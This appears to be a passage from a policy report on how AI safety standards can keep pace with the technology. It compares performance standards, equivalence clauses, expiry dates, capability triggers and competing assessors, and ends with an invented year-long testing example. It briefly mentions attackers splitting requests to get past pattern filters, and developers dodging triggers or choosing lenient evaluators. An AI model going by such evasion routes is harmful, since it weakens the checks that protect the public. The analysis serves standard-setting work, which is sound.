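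Roberts and Ziosi would have formal standards bodies write management standards for well-understood problems, and leave detailed tests to industry groups and government AI safety institutes, which can work faster. Their interviews were about fairness in language models, and they do not claim that this case is representative. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad legal principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and add specific rules as regulators gain expertise. This approach depends on regulators being able to judge a company's practices before they know enough to write specific rules.

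### Designs meant to prevent freezing

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an AI standard must either change as fast as the technology or stay so abstract that it gives auditors little guidance. Standards writers in other fields have tried several ways around this problem.

#### Goals with open methods

A performance standard sets a goal and leaves the method open. Its drafters have to supply a way to measure the result and a penalty for missing it. A Mercatus Center paper repeats a saying from the US aviation regulator that the purest performance standard is "Be safe", which gives a company almost no guidance. Drafters can also be so specific that they leave companies no real choice of method. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes OMB's view that a standard with only one feasible way to meet it is not really a performance standard.

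Pollution permits for power stations are a good precedent for setting a goal and leaving the method open, since they led to better scrubbers. New Zealand's building rules also gave builders flexibility, but The Regulatory Review reports that the country ended up with as many as 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. A leak may not appear until years after the builder has been paid, and an AI model's faults may also appear only after its release. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises governments to look closely at how they will enforce such rules. Without a good measure and frequent checks, regulators have to trust the company to meet the goal.

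#### "Or equivalent" clauses

A standard can name one method that is certain to comply and let a company use another if it can show an assessor that the result is at least as good. American model building codes have long let local officials approve alternative materials this way, yet many towns kept out plastic pipe. Officials take little risk in rejecting a new material, but they may be blamed if they approve one that fails.

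The clause also puts the burden of proof on the inventor. An AI company with a new test could face the same kind of delay as the maker of the first medical device in a category, unless the assessor already had a way to compare tests.

#### Expiry dates and scheduled review

A standard with a scheduled review stays in force unless the committee changes it, while one with an expiry date lapses unless the committee renews it. Review alone may not remove a bad rule. NIST kept its faulty password formula through two new editions after researchers had shown its weakness. Reviewers need evidence about whether a rule works, so *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls for regular checks on how well AI standards work.

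An expiry date puts more pressure on a committee. The IETF's drafts lapse after six months unless their authors revise them, but nobody's legal duties depend on a draft. If a safety standard lapsed after a year and its replacement took two, companies would have no standard for a year. Opponents could also get rid of the standard by delaying its renewal.

#### Thresholds tied to stated events

The online essay *Safety standards* defines an AI safety standard as an observable triggering condition plus a set of obligations, written in advance, that apply once the condition is met. In its example, a developer whose model can replicate autonomously must spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits during the month before deployment. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is at least $5 million.

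Jensen and Thursby's model supports standards that depend on later discoveries, and Japan has used a related idea for appliances since the late 1990s. Its Top Runner programme bases efficiency targets on the best products on sale, so a better product leads to a stricter target in the next round. Manufacturers beat the early targets for products such as televisions and refrigerators. But because the targets are based on existing products, they may require little new invention.

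The main difficulty is choosing the event. Autonomous replication was a sensible choice in 2023, but the leading AI companies later dropped it as a trigger. Anthropic expects a similar problem with its own proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. It suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. A developer may also avoid the trigger by not looking for the event, so somebody else has to be able to check.

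#### Undated references in law

A law can refer to the current edition of a standard, so each revision takes effect without a new law. But US federal agencies generally have to name a particular edition when they cite an outside standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, adopted many industry standards in 1971 and was still citing some of those editions decades after newer ones had replaced them. It reduced the damage by not penalising employers who followed a newer edition that protected workers at least as well.

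An undated reference avoids this delay but lets a private committee change the law. A company could also break the law because of a revision it had not seen. Schiff warns that more adaptable standards may lose some of the predictability that makes standards useful. The "living standard" for HTML partly addresses this problem by keeping dated copies. A government can also keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as compliance, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, although officials would then have to examine each revision.

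#### Competing assessors

When several organisations check the same requirement, each with its own methods, a better test can come into use as soon as one of them adopts it, without a committee vote. But companies that choose their own assessors may pick the most lenient, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

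Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. A similar approach has worked for pollution audits. In a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a common pool, and researchers rechecked some of the readings. These auditors gave far fewer false passes than auditors whom the factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories they audited cut pollution. But random assignment requires enough competent assessors, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI does not yet have a mature supply of them.

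### One requirement written two ways

An invented example shows how these problems play out over a year. Suppose a government wants developers to check, before release, whether a model would help unskilled people break into computer networks. It could write the requirement as a design standard:

*Give the model the 40 tasks in Test H, with ten attempts at each. If it solves more than 20, block requests that match the listed attack patterns.*

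Or it could write a performance standard:

*Show that novices who use the model are less than twice as likely to break into a test network as novices without it. Otherwise, add safeguards until this is true.*

Test H takes a day and costs a few thousand pounds. The performance standard needs a study of people. If 10% of novices succeed without help, the limit is 20%, and researchers need about 200 people in each group to tell those two rates apart reliably. At £500 a person, the 400 participants would cost £200,000, and the study might take six weeks.

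| Month | What happens | Design standard | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Leading models solve 10–15 tasks; 12% of novices succeed with their help | Models pass in a day | Models pass after six weeks |
| April | A new model solves 24 tasks; 25% of novices succeed with it | Its developer must block the listed patterns | Its developer must add safeguards of its own choice |
| July | Every leading model solves at least 38 tasks; a weak model solves 22 because it saw the answers in training | All of them must block the listed patterns | The weak model passes without safeguards |
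| October | Attackers learn to split an attack into requests that match no listed pattern | New models can still comply by blocking the old patterns | New models need a better safeguard |
| December | A committee starts work on a replacement for Test H | The old test stays in force for at least 18 months | Companies and assessors are already using other tests |

Until July, the two standards lead to much the same decisions, and the design standard costs far less. After that, Test H no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones, and it burdens a small company whose model is harmless. By October it also discourages better safeguards, because a developer that invents a filter for split attacks must keep running the old one as well, while a competitor that does nothing new still complies.

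No committee has to update the performance standard, but its results are hard to compare. Suppose one company gives its novices two days, and 10% succeed without the model and 24% with it. Another company, with an equally dangerous model, gives them two hours, and 2% succeed without the model and 3% with it because they run out of time. The first model fails and the second passes. An assessor could prevent this by specifying the time allowed and the kind of people to recruit, but each added requirement makes the standard more like a design standard.

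Testing every small update for six weeks would also be impractical. Anthropic's proposal requires a new system card (a public summary of a model's tests and abilities) only when a model is "materially more capable" than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A testing rule could use the same trigger, though someone would have to decide what counts as material. Both versions of the requirement also apply only before release, so neither would address models already in use in October.

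Adding some features of the other designs would improve the design standard. An "or equivalent" clause would let the small company submit a study of novices in July, and let the inventor of the better filter drop the old one in October. An event clause could retire Test H once any model solved 36 tasks. But if a replacement took 18 months, developers would have no test from July until the January after next. To avoid the gap, the drafters would need to prepare a harder test in advance and keep its tasks secret so that models could not learn the answers.
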